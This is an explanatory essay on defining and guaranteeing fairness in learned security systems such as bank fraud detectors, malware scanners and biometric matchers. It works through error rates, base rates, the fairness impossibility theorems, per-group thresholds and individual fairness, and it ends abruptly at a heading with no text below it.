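# Fairness and Other Required Properties of Learned Security Systems: What Can Be Defined and What Can Be Guaranteed

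## Learned security systems and what may be required of them

A learned security system is a trained computer model whose output people use to detect, block or investigate a suspected threat or wrongdoer. Banks run such models to find fraudulent accounts, app stores to find malicious software (malware), and police forces to search for faces. Older security tools mostly work from lists. A traditional antivirus program, for example, compares a file with the signatures of known viruses and finds only what is already catalogued. A trained model can also detect new material that resembles its training examples, but no person wrote the rule by which it decides. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, call machine learning one of the key enablers of security work, from analysing malware to detecting intruders in computer networks.

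Learned security systems assess people and their property, so customers, regulators and engineers rarely ask only for a high success rate. They also want the systems to treat groups of people fairly and to withstand deliberate deception.

### From features to an action

Account fraud shows the steps most clearly. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of artificial records modelled on real online applications for accounts at a large consumer bank. Fraudsters apply under a stolen or invented identity, use up the credit line and disappear, and the bank bears the loss. The model receives each application as thirty features, which are recorded facts such as the applicant's employment status, whether the phone number is valid, and how often applications have come from the same postal area. Training on past applications, each labelled fraudulent or legitimate,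 produces a function that turns the features into a score. The bank then picks a threshold, the score above which the system flags an application, and refuses to open an account for any flagged applicant.

Malware detection works the same way. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google staff, describes how Google Play Protect scores each new Android app for the probability that it is abusive. Apps that score above the threshold are sent for further action, which may include human review, and the system keeps monitoring the apps that passed.

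In police face search, the features are numbers that a neural network computes from an image of a face. The score measures how closely that face resembles each face on a list of wanted people. The system reports a possible match when the score is above the threshold, and an officer decides what to do.

The model supplies only the score. People choose the threshold and the action, and both affect how much harm an error does. A bank that phoned flagged applicants instead of refusing them would do less harm to those flagged by mistake, even with the same model.

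### Counting the errors

Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts and 1% of them are fraudulent. That 1% is the base rate, the share of a population that a system is meant to detect. Suppose also that the bank's detection system flags 80% of the fraudulent accounts and 800 innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 800 | 98,200 | 99,000 |
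| Total | 1,600 | 98,400 | 100,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of guilty cases that the system flags, in this case 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 800 of 99,000, or 0.81%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are guilty, here 800 of 1,600, or 50%. An innocent customer therefore has less than a 1% chance of being flagged, yet half of the flagged customers are innocent. These figures differ because the first divides the 800 wrongly flagged customers by all innocent customers, while the second divides them by all flagged customers.

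Writing *b* for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the connection is

precision = (*b* × TPR) / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR).

If fraud became ten times rarer and the two rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 50% to about 9%. The base-rate fallacy is taking a low false positive rate as proof that most alarms are correct. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the warning in this field to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and finds that the fallacy persists two decades later. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. When there is one attack per hundred harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones.

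Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here. The bank's system makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, so it is 99% accurate, but a system that never flagged anyone would make the same number of errors. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) adds that, in police use, a single accuracy figure can hide large differences in error rates between demographic groups.

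Thresholds in real use can be much harsher than the one in the example. Jesus and colleagues set theirs for a false positive rate of 5%, and report that clients in fraud detection typically impose a limit of this kind to balance fraud losses against the loss of annoyed customers. At that rate, the model would flag 4,950 innocent people among the 100,000 accounts above. Even if it caught all 1,000 fraudsters, about five flags in six would be wrong.

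### What sets security apart from lending and hiring

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning was developed using data from outside security. The datasets that Jesus and colleagues list as the most popular cover incomes in the 1994 US census, the risk that an accused person will reoffend, and German credit applicants of the 1970s. Results from such data apply only partly to security.

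A security flag is an accusation. A fraud flag casts suspicion on an applicant's honesty, whereas a loan rejection reflects a guess about the applicant's future finances. A false biometric match can even put someone in jail, and Kleidermacher and colleagues note that researchers have seldom studied what follows when it does.

Wrongdoing is also rare, so nearly everyone the system judges is innocent, and even a small error rate affects many people. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) examined proposals to scan private messages on users' own phones for illegal content. They point out that with billions of messages sent each day, a false positive rate of one in a thousand would leave staff with millions of messages to assess.

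Operators often keep a security model secret because knowledge of it helps people evade it. Sometimes the law also effectively requires secrecy. Abelson and colleagues argue that when the training material is illegal to possess, as with images of child abuse, the model cannot be public either, because attackers may be able to extract the images from it. Secrecy makes it very hard for outsiders to find out what the system targets.

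Two more differences matter mainly once a system is in use. Opponents change their behaviour to escape detection, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused was a fraudster. Lenders have the second problem too, because a refused borrower has no chance to repay, but in security all these difficulties tend to occur together.

### Wish, specification and guarantee

The requirement that a system "must be fair" is too vague to check, and so are many more carefully worded ones. In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, put forward a principle of equity for police access to phones, under which a proposal should offer meaningful safeguards against making existing disparities in law enforcement worse. Abelson and colleagues applied this principle to message scanning, where they took it to require that errors do not fall disproportionately on minorities.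 In their example, if a word filter includes Albanian slang for drugs and guns, but its makers had little innocent Albanian text to train it on, it may well flag Albanian speakers wrongly. Two inspectors could still disagree about whether this filter complied, because nobody has fixed which errors count, which groups to compare, or how large a difference is disproportionate.

A specification settles such matters, so that a system either meets it or does not. The bank's specification might require that, among innocent applicants, the false positive rate of the less-flagged age group be at least 0.8 times that of the more-flagged group. Jesus and colleagues measured this ratio, with age 50 as the dividing line, and chose it because being flagged penalizes the applicant. Their models with the best fraud detection scored around 0.3, so innocent older applicants were more than three times as likely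 as innocent younger ones to be refused as fraudsters. The 0.8 threshold is an illustration. Measuring the ratio does not determine what the threshold should be, so someone has to choose it and be accountable for the choice. Other definitions of fairness compete with this one, and some of them cannot be satisfied at the same time.

A precise requirement may still be inadequate. A system that flagged every applicant would have a ratio of exactly 1, so the bank's specification would also need to limit the false positive rates.

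In biometrics, the recognition of people by face or fingerprint, fairness is already being defined and tested. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), carried out with the US General Services Administration, tested services that check a person's identity online. To address concern about unequal access to public benefits, it defined inequity in terms of the false negative rates of groups within a demographic category. (Biometric engineers call a match a positive, so a false negative here is a genuine person turned away, the counterpart of an innocent applicant flagged as a fraudster.) According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 says that testers should report differences and ratios of error rates between groups, but prescribes no single measure of fairness, so a supplier could comply fully and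 still report an enormous gap. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has concluded that no existing metric covers every aspect of fairness. The same paper observes that most researchers still report accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, which is of little help to a buyer assessing a product that applies one threshold to everybody.

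A guarantee is an argument that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. Some guarantees are mathematical proofs about every input of a given kind, while others are statistical and rest on a sample. Kleidermacher and colleagues repeat a question from a 2022 fingerprint study by Godbole and colleagues: if a system correctly accepts 99.5% of men and 99.2% of women, how much data does it take to say with 95% confidence that the difference is real? By the usual formula, roughly 5,500 independent comparisons for each sex would reduce the margin of error to the size of the gap. Guaranteeing fairness is harder. A test that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small, so the guarantee needs positive evidence that the gap is below the permitted limit.

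The assumptions behind a result need as much scrutiny as the calculations. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on learned security systems from leading conferences and judged that the data in 90% of them was at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem. Results from such data are weak evidence of how a system will perform in use, even when the requirement is stated exactly. The review found a similar weakness in claims about evasion, in which an attacker alters a malicious input so that the system lets it through. A claim that a system resists evasion is too vague to assess unless it specifies what the attacker knows and can change, and more than half the papers specified this at least partly inadequately.

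For any property that people require of these systems, we can ask whether anyone can define it exactly and whether anyone can show that a given system has it.

### What Google's survey found little studied

Kleidermacher and colleagues reviewed research and surveyed consumers in eight countries. They named three topics that researchers had "rarely examined": the fairness of fingerprint systems, the fairness of anti-spoofing (the detection of photographs, replayed videos or masks held up to a camera in place of a face), and whether bias in malware detectors helps explain why infection rates differ between regions and groups of users. For the first two, they relied on reviews and studies published between 2019 and 2022, so parts of the list were already a few years old when it appeared.

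*A large-scale operational study of fingerprint quality and demographics* (Galbally, Cepilovs and colleagues, 2024) partly fills this gap for fingerprints. It analysed prints that 15,942 visa applicants gave at consulates and similar sites in 2022. On a standard quality score, men averaged 59 and women 49, and women's scores varied more. The researchers suspect this is because scanners at the usual resolution, and the software behind them, suit the larger fingers and wider ridges of adult men. They had no access to the images and did not measure wrong matches or refusals, though quality scores are designed to predict those errors. Godbole and colleagues had earlier found that poor images explained most of the differences they observed between groups. If image quality itself depends on sex, the unfairness remains, but it comes from the scanner rather than the matching software.

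Work on anti-spoofing has continued, but the evidence is thin. Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026), in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, still describe demographic bias as largely unaddressed. They tested several models on one multi-ethnic dataset and call their results preliminary. Their best model had an average error rate of 0.66% for African and 0.53% for East Asian subjects. They claim that this gap of 0.13 percentage points is 83% smaller than the gap of 0.75 in earlier work, but the earlier gap was in accuracy, which is a different measure. The system also brightened and sharpened images by different amounts according to the subject's ethnicity, so a phone or border gate would need to know the subject's ethnicity first. The small gap held only between the groups on which the model had trained. For Central Asian subjects, whom the researchers had kept out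 of training, the model rejected 2.89% of genuine faces, four to six times the rate for the other two groups. An older type of network rejected 10.44%.

The malware question looks the most open of the three. An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows one way bias could arise. They trained a well-known detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese stores, and it caught 96% of the malware in a test with the same mix of sources. When the malware came from Google Play too, the figure was 85%. The web address of Google's own store was among the features the detector most strongly associated with harmless apps, so it had partly learned to tell stores apart. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) hypothesizes that the same imbalance significantly degrades detectors. *Exploring Hidden Geographic Disparities in Android Apps* (2025) documents apps that look identical to users but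 differ from country to country, which is another reason to doubt that a detector tested in one market will do as well in another. These studies make regional bias plausible, but connecting it with infection rates would require separating the detector's errors from other things that vary by region, such as how strictly stores vet apps and how cautious users are.

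## Equal error rates between groups, and why the definitions conflict

The specification suggested for the bank compares the false positive rates of older and younger applicants. It is an example of group fairness, which requires some statistic of a system's decisions to be equal, or nearly equal, between groups that differ in a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as age, sex or ethnicity, for which the law or the operator restricts unequal treatment. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers have defined dozens of statistics for such comparisons. Five are enough to show the main conflicts.

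Suppose the bank has a second group of 100,000 customers, and 2% of their accounts are fraudulent. In each group, the system flags 80% of the fraudulent accounts, and half of the accounts it flags are fraudulent.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent accounts flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
| Innocent accounts | 99,000 | 98,000 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
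| Share of all accounts flagged | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0.81% | 1.63% |

An innocent customer in the second group is twice as likely to be flagged as one in the first. An auditor who looked only at the flags would miss this, because a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

### Five definitions

In the formulas below, P(flag | innocent, group 1) means the share of innocent people in group 1 whom the system flags, and the other expressions follow the same pattern.

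**Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

P(flag | group 1) = P(flag | group 2).

Statistical parity protects a group from attracting more suspicion than others, and anyone can check it by counting flags, without knowing who is guilty. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, notes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. It works poorly for accusations when base rates differ. The bank could comply by flagging another 1,600 accounts in the first group, but only 200 fraudsters there remain undetected, so at least 1,400 of the new flags would fall on innocent people.

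Demographic parity usually comes with a tolerance. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the common one, the four-fifths rule from US employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. When flags are rare, the result depends on whether the rule is applied to clearances or to flags. The bank clears 98.4% of the first group and 96.8% of the second, a ratio of 0.98, which passes. It flags 1.6% and 3.2%, a ratio of 0.5, which fails.

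**Equal false positive rates** concern innocent people only:

P(flag | innocent, group 1) = P(flag | innocent, group 2).

Under this rule, innocent customers in both groups face the same average risk of being flagged. The rule protects people less once they have been flagged, because a flag may still be much weaker evidence of fraud in one group than in the other. It also doesn't require the system to catch any particular amount of fraud. If thieves mostly steal the identities of people in one group, the system can miss most of those thefts and still satisfy the rule.

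**Equalized odds**, or error rate balance, closes that last gap by adding a condition on the guilty:

P(flag | guilty, group 1) = P(flag | guilty, group 2).

Equalized odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, so the system can't be more lenient towards offenders in one group than in another. Bargh points out that it relies on a dependable record of who was really guilty, but a bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid the loan.

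**Equal precision**, or predictive parity, starts from the flag and asks how often it is right:

P(guilty | flag, group 1) = P(guilty | flag, group 2).

Equal precision protects people under investigation, because a flag is equally strong evidence against a member of either group. However, innocent people in the group with the higher base rate are more likely to be flagged, as the bank's second group shows.

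**Calibration** extends the same idea to every score *s*:

P(guilty | score *s*, group 1) = P(guilty | score *s*, group 2).

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines a score as calibrated if, among people with the same score, the same share are guilty in each group. A stricter version also requires that share to equal the score, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 are guilty. An investigator can then interpret a score without knowing which group the person belongs to. Precision, the share of flagged people who are guilty, can still differ between groups. For example, if flagged people score either 0.9 or 0.5, precision is 70% in a group where half of them score 0.9, and 54% in a group where only a tenth do. A calibrated system can also judge people by their group alone. A bank that scored everyone in one group at 1% and everyone in another at 2% would be perfectly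 calibrated if those were the groups' actual rates of guilt.

Which definition matters most depends on how the system's output is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads. By that reasoning, a bank that refuses flagged applicants outright has more reason to compare false positive rates across groups than a bank that only telephones them.

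### Why the definitions conflict

The doubling in the second group follows from arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. It contains *pN* guilty people, and the system flags TPR × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones, so the system flags TPR × *pN* × (1 − precision)/precision innocent people. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* innocent people in the group gives

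FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × TPR.

The first factor is the odds of guilt, which are 1 to 99 in the first group and 2 to 98 in the second, or 2.02 times as high. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, the second group's false positive rate must also be 2.02 times as high, whatever model the bank uses.

The bank can equalize any two of the three quantities if it lets the third differ. In each case, the first group stays at 80% caught, 50% precision and a 0.81% false positive rate.

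| What the bank equalizes | Fraud caught in second group | Innocent accounts flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and true positive rate | 80% | 1,600 | 1.63% | 50% |
| Both error rates | 80% | 792 | 0.81% | 67% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 40% | 792 | 0.81% | 50% |

These rows are arithmetically possible, but the bank may have no model that achieves them. For example, the bank would need a better detector to catch 80% of the second group's fraud with half as many false alarms.

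Chouldechova's theorem generalizes the example. If two groups have different base rates, no system can have the same precision, the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate in both, provided it catches at least some guilty people and flags at least some innocent ones. The result has two exceptions of practical interest. One is equal base rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the other as a perfect classifier, but the identity requires less than that. If a system never flags an innocent person, its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, even if it misses some of the guilty. A virus scanner that flags only exact copies of known viruses comes close to this. (A system that catches nobody guilty also escapes, uselessly.)

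The theorem grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for the risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both claims. In those records 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision could not also have equal error rates. Keeping precision equal while lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who did reoffend.

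Those base rates came from records of detected crimes. Chouldechova warns that if the authorities catch offenders from one group more often, comparing error rates may be misleading. Banks have the same problem because their base rates count only confirmed fraud. Adjusting the data does not solve this problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then suggested parity, but audit-study data still showed a gap of about 10%.

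Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, which applies before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in the strict version: of the people in each group who receive score *s*, a share *s* are guilty.
- Balance for the negative class: innocent people have the same average score in both groups.
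- Balance for the positive class: guilty people have the same average score in both groups.

According to the theorem, a scoring method can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, meaning that the recorded features determine every person's guilt or innocence.

The proof is short. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of guilty people in it. Let *x* be the average score of the innocent and *y* that of the guilty, which the balance conditions make the same in both groups. Averaging over a group with base rate *p* gives (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and therefore

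*x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

For the bank, *x* would have to equal both (1 − *y*)/99 and (1 − *y*)/49. The only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so every fraudster scores 1 and every innocent customer scores 0.

This second theorem also applies to a system that makes no false accusations but misses some of the guilty, because calibration covers unflagged people too. If the bank caught 80% of the fraud in each group with no false alarms, 0.2% of the unflagged accounts in the first group would be fraudulent, compared with 0.4% in the second, so no single score could be correct for both. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result holds however the scores are produced, so it would still apply if human judges replaced the model.

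Demographic parity also conflicts with the other definitions. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), which surveys this work, reports a proof by Barocas and colleagues that, in the survey's terms, any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ. For instance, if both error rates were equal between the groups, the bank would flag 1.6% of the first group and 2.4% of the second. Only a system whose flags were unrelated to guilt could equalize those shares too.

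All these results take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead let people decide whether to offend based on the consequences. In their scheme, an authority first equalizes the error rates by partly randomizing its decisions, then adjusts the penalties until both groups offend equally often, which makes precision equal too. However, two people with the same flag may receive different penalties because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty present this as a trade-off and do not recommend it. The scheme would also be hard to apply to the bank, because the penalty would have to deter thieves who are using other people's names.

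### What a small tolerance buys

Few operators need rates to be exactly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly satisfying the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Base rates of 1% and 2% are only one percentage point apart, so this version may still allow the bank to nearly satisfy all three.

Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that keep all three equal between groups, either exactly or within a tolerance. They used a grid of whole percentages. With no tolerance, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When each quantity could differ by up to 10 points, they found 199,314. A tolerance of 5 points still allowed many solutions as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. Chouldechova likewise found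 that letting precision differ slightly between black and white defendants allowed a wide range of error rates.

Bell and colleagues then searched for acceptable selections in five real datasets, which covered school examinations, loans, diabetes and census records. For a Ukrainian geography examination, where the base rates were 4.2% for girls and 6.3% for boys, they found some at every selection size they tried. For the Ukrainian language examination, where the rates were 4.3% and 10.7%, they found none. Because the search used the true outcomes, a success shows that an acceptable selection exists, but not that a model could find it from the features alone.

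Tolerances in percentage points are also unsuitable for rare events. Bell and colleagues suggest that a gap in false positive rates of 2, 5 or even 10 points may be satisfactory in some settings. The bank's original rates of 0.81% and 1.63% would pass because they are less than one point apart, although one is about double the other. A 5-point tolerance would also allow rates of 0.1% and 5%, where one is 50 times the other.

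A ratio avoids this problem. Suppose the lower false positive rate must be at least 0.8 times the higher, the illustrative limit in the bank's specification. The second group's rate may then rise to 1.01%, or 990 false alarms. If the system still catches 80% of the fraud, precision in the second group is 62%, compared with 67% under exact equality. The tolerance narrows the gap in precision from 17 points to 12, which helps but leaves most of the conflict in place.

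### A ceiling on false alarms

Fauss and Choi (2025), in *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, give up equality as the goal. They work for the testing organization ETS, and their problem is catching people who cheat in examinations. They doubt that test takers would prefer a detector with false alarm rates of 30% and 35% in two groups to one with rates of 5% and 15%, although most definitions would rate the first as fairer. ("False alarm rate" is another name for the false positive rate.) Their own requirement is a ceiling, α, for every group:

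maximize P(flag | cheater), subject to P(flag | honest, group *g*) ≤ α for every group *g*.

An operator can explain to the people affected that an honest test taker's chance of a false flag is at most α, whatever group they belong to. The maximization rules out detectors that perform equally badly for everyone, such as one that flags at random.

Fauss and Choi derive the best possible detector under this requirement. Let *c*(*x*) be how common the feature values *x* are among cheaters, and *h*₁(*x*), *h*₂(*x*) and so on how common they are among honest members of each group. (For continuous features, these are probability densities.) The detector flags a test taker with features *x* when

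*c*(*x*) > λ₁*h*₁(*x*) + λ₂*h*₂(*x*) + …

The left side is the gain in cheaters caught from flagging people with those features. The right side measures how much flagging them uses up each group's limited allowance of false alarms, and each weight λ sets how heavily one group's false alarms count. If a group would stay below the ceiling anyway, its weight is zero, and any group with a positive weight is exactly at the ceiling.

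The standard likelihood ratio test compares how common the features are among cheaters with how common they are among honest people as a whole, and flags when the ratio passes a cutoff. It has the same form as Fauss and Choi's rule, except that it weights each group by its share of the honest population. For a given overall false alarm rate, no other rule catches more cheaters. But a small group whose honest members resemble cheaters hardly affects the test, and most of the false alarms can fall on that group. Fauss and Choi's rule takes its weights from the ceiling, so group size no longer determines how much each group's false alarms count.

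They illustrate the difference with synthetic data on three groups of equal size. Each test taker has two features between 0 and 1, which represent the suspicion scores of two AI models. In part of this range, the scores of honest members of group 2 overlap heavily with those of cheaters. The ceiling is 10%, and both detectors catch about 87% of cheaters.

| False alarm rate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
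|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio test | 4.16% | 12.98% | 8.25% | 8.5% |
| Detector with ceiling | 8.35% | 10.11% | 9.97% | 9.5% |

Group 2's rate is slightly above the ceiling, probably because Fauss and Choi estimated the weights and rates by random sampling. Group 1 has a weight of zero. Based on the published values of λ, group 2 has 64% of the total weight and group 3 has 36%, although the paper's text gives 26% for group 3.

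For every 1,000 honest people in each group, the ceiling results in 29 fewer false accusations in group 2, but 42 more in group 1 and 17 more in group 3. Fauss and Choi acknowledge the higher average and leave operators to judge each case. Members of group 1 could fairly object that their risk has doubled, and the only answer is that the risk is still below a level someone has declared acceptable. The argument therefore depends heavily on how α was chosen.

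The definition is practical in security because it doesn't require a detection rate for each group, which would be hard to estimate from the few confirmed offenders. Fauss and Choi add that group labels can lose their meaning once someone cheats, as when a native French speaker copies an essay by a native Mandarin speaker. Similarly, the age on a fraudulent bank application may be that of the person whose identity was stolen.

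However, a ceiling on the false positive rate does not control precision. With fraud at 1%, even a false positive rate of 5% means that about five in six flags are wrong, so a bank would need a much lower ceiling than the 10% in the example.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Operators can also change the errors of a finished model by setting a different threshold for each group. If the bank raises the threshold for its second group, it flags fewer innocent members of that group, and the false positive rate can fall to 0.81%, but the bank also catches less of the group's fraud. Equalizing both error rates generally also requires some randomization, a method that Penn and Patty credit to Hardt, Price and Srebro. Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, the best response to the conflict may be to accept unequal precision, and notes that separate thresholds are one way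 to do so.

The objection is that the system then treats people differently because of their group. The bank may refuse an applicant in the first group with a score of 0.7 and accept one in the second group with the same score. Fauss and Choi keep group membership out of their detector for this reason. They use it only to calculate the weights, so groups influence where the boundary lies, but two test takers with identical features always get the same decision.

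The strength of the objection depends on whether the scores are calibrated. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of fraud in one group and a 50% chance in the other, a single threshold already holds the two groups to different standards of evidence, and separate thresholds can correct that. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that without calibration, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with equal scores differently. If 0.7 means the same in both groups, separate thresholds do impose different standards, and the operator needs another justification for them.

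Attackers can exploit thresholds that differ between groups. To apply them, the system must know each person's group when it makes a decision, and in bank fraud detection that information comes from the applicant. Once thieves learn that the bank is more lenient towards one group, they have a reason to apply under identities from that group. That group's base rate of fraud would rise, and the bank would need to adjust the thresholds again.

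### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

In *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), the philosopher Robert Long argues that one of the conflicting requirements, equality of false positive rates, does not measure fairness at all, so giving it up involves no loss of fairness.

1. Whether a procedure treats someone fairly depends on how it handles the evidence about that person.
2. A procedure with calibrated scores and one threshold handles everyone's evidence alike, because people who pose the same risk get the same decision.
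3. A group's false positive rate depends on something else as well, namely how risk is spread among the group's other members.
4. Where that spread differs between groups, a procedure that treats each person alike can still produce unequal false positive rates.
5. Making the rates equal then requires different thresholds, so that people who pose the same risk get different decisions, which is unfair to some of them.

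Unequal false positive rates can therefore occur without unfairness, and removing them can create it.

The bank's figures illustrate the third premise. Suppose 100,000 more customers join the second group, all so clearly innocent that the system flags none of them. The group now has 198,000 innocent members and still has 1,600 false alarms, so its false positive rate falls from 1.63% to 0.81%, the same as the first group's. Yet the bank has not changed how it treats any existing customer. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) lists this sensitivity to people far from the threshold among the known problems with comparing error rates. It also notes that practitioners still commonly use these comparisons to look for bias, and that popular fairness toolkits include them.

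One reply challenges the first premise by separating belief from treatment. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, a law review article, connects equal precision with belief and error rates with fair treatment. This suggests that the bank can use a calibrated score to decide what to believe about a customer, but how it treats the customer is a separate question. Chouldechova shows that if a flag brings a fixed extra penalty, the gap between the average penalties of innocent people in two groups equals that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Innocent customers in the bank's second group therefore bear twice the burden on average, and as Kleinberg and colleagues write of innocent people in a higher-scoring group, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Long can answer that each customer faces the consequences of his or her own evidence, not the group average,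 and that the bank weighs that evidence the same way for everyone.

The second premise is more vulnerable, because it takes the evidence as given. Suppose a system with calibrated scores flags everyone who scores above 0.5. In one group, half the people score 0.9 and half score 0.1. In another, half score 0.6 and half score 0.1. The first group has a base rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%. The second has a lower base rate, 35%, but a false positive rate of 31%. The second group's rate is higher because the system has poorer information about that group and is worse at separating its innocent members from its guilty ones, not because more of its members are guilty. The operator decided which features to collect and whose records to train on, so it may be responsible for the difference even though it applied the same threshold to everybody.

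This seems the strongest reply to Long. It gives the comparison of false positive rates a use that calibration cannot replace, though it does not restore equality as the definition of fairness. Long allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly, and the identity helps to show when they do. In the bank's case, the odds of fraud account for the whole gap. In the example with poorer information, the odds alone would have given the second group the lower rate, but weak precision gave it the higher one.

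Deterrence is another reason to equalize error rates. Penn and Patty describe a result by Jung and colleagues (2020) that assumes people decide whether to offend partly based on how the system will classify them. If the evidence is equally informative in both groups, the rule that minimizes crime has equal error rates. People have less reason to be honest when the system often flags honest people too. At the bank's rates the effect would be tiny, because honesty lowers the chance of a flag by 79 percentage points in the first group and 78 in the second. The effect would be larger for a system that wrongly flags a third of innocent people.

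Long's third premise also creates a problem for Fauss and Choi's ceiling. A bank could meet a limit on its false positive rate by counting dormant accounts that no system would flag. A specification that limits false positive rates, whether by a ceiling or by a ratio, therefore has to state which innocent people the rate includes.

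## Treating similar people alike

Group statistics are averages, so a system can equalize them and still treat individuals arbitrarily. Suppose a bank has 4,000 innocent customers, 1,000 in each combination of age group and sex, and its system flags 40 of them.

| Innocent customers flagged | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Younger | 0 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 1% |
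| Both ages | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The false positive rate is 1% for both age groups and both sexes, but everyone falsely accused is an older woman or a younger man. The bank could instead compare all four combinations of age and sex. Even if each combination had ten flags, the system might have picked those ten people by the first letter of their surnames. Two older women whose records differ only in surname could then get different decisions, and no comparison by age or sex would reveal it.

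Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, point out that equal selection rates also allow a firm to deliberately select unqualified members of a group, to build a case against selecting more of them. They propose individual fairness instead, which requires that people who are similar in the relevant respects get similar decisions.

### A distance between people

The definition starts from a distance *d*(*x*, *y*), usually between 0 and 1, that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. The system *M* gives each person a probability of each outcome. It is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

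*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* is the difference between the two sets of probabilities. When the only outcomes are "flag" and "no flag", *D* is the gap between the two people's chances of a flag. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the system flags one with probability 30%, it must flag the other with a probability between 20% and 40%. (A version that allows a constant times the distance is equivalent, because rescaling the distance absorbs the constant.)

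Most security systems break this rule at the threshold. If a bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.7, an applicant at 0.699 has a refusal probability of 0 and an applicant at 0.701 has a refusal probability of 1, so the rule holds only if the distance between them, as the rule measures it, is at least 1. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the system decide partly at random, with a probability of refusal that rises gradually. Few banks would want to tell a customer that their account was refused partly by chance. A bank could apply the rule only to the scores, but its decisions would still change abruptly at the threshold.

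A system that flagged everyone with the same probability would satisfy the rule but be useless. Dwork and colleagues treat usefulness separately. The operator picks the system with the smallest expected loss among all those that obey the rule, and can find it using a standard method called linear programming.

Rare flags require a different *D*, because tolerances in percentage points are as unsuitable for comparing two people as for comparing two groups. Dwork and colleagues also offer a measure based on the logarithm of the ratio between the two people's probabilities. Under that measure, a system may give two people flag probabilities of 0.1% and 5% only if they are at least 3.9 apart, on a scale where similar people are well below 1 apart.

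### Who sets the distance

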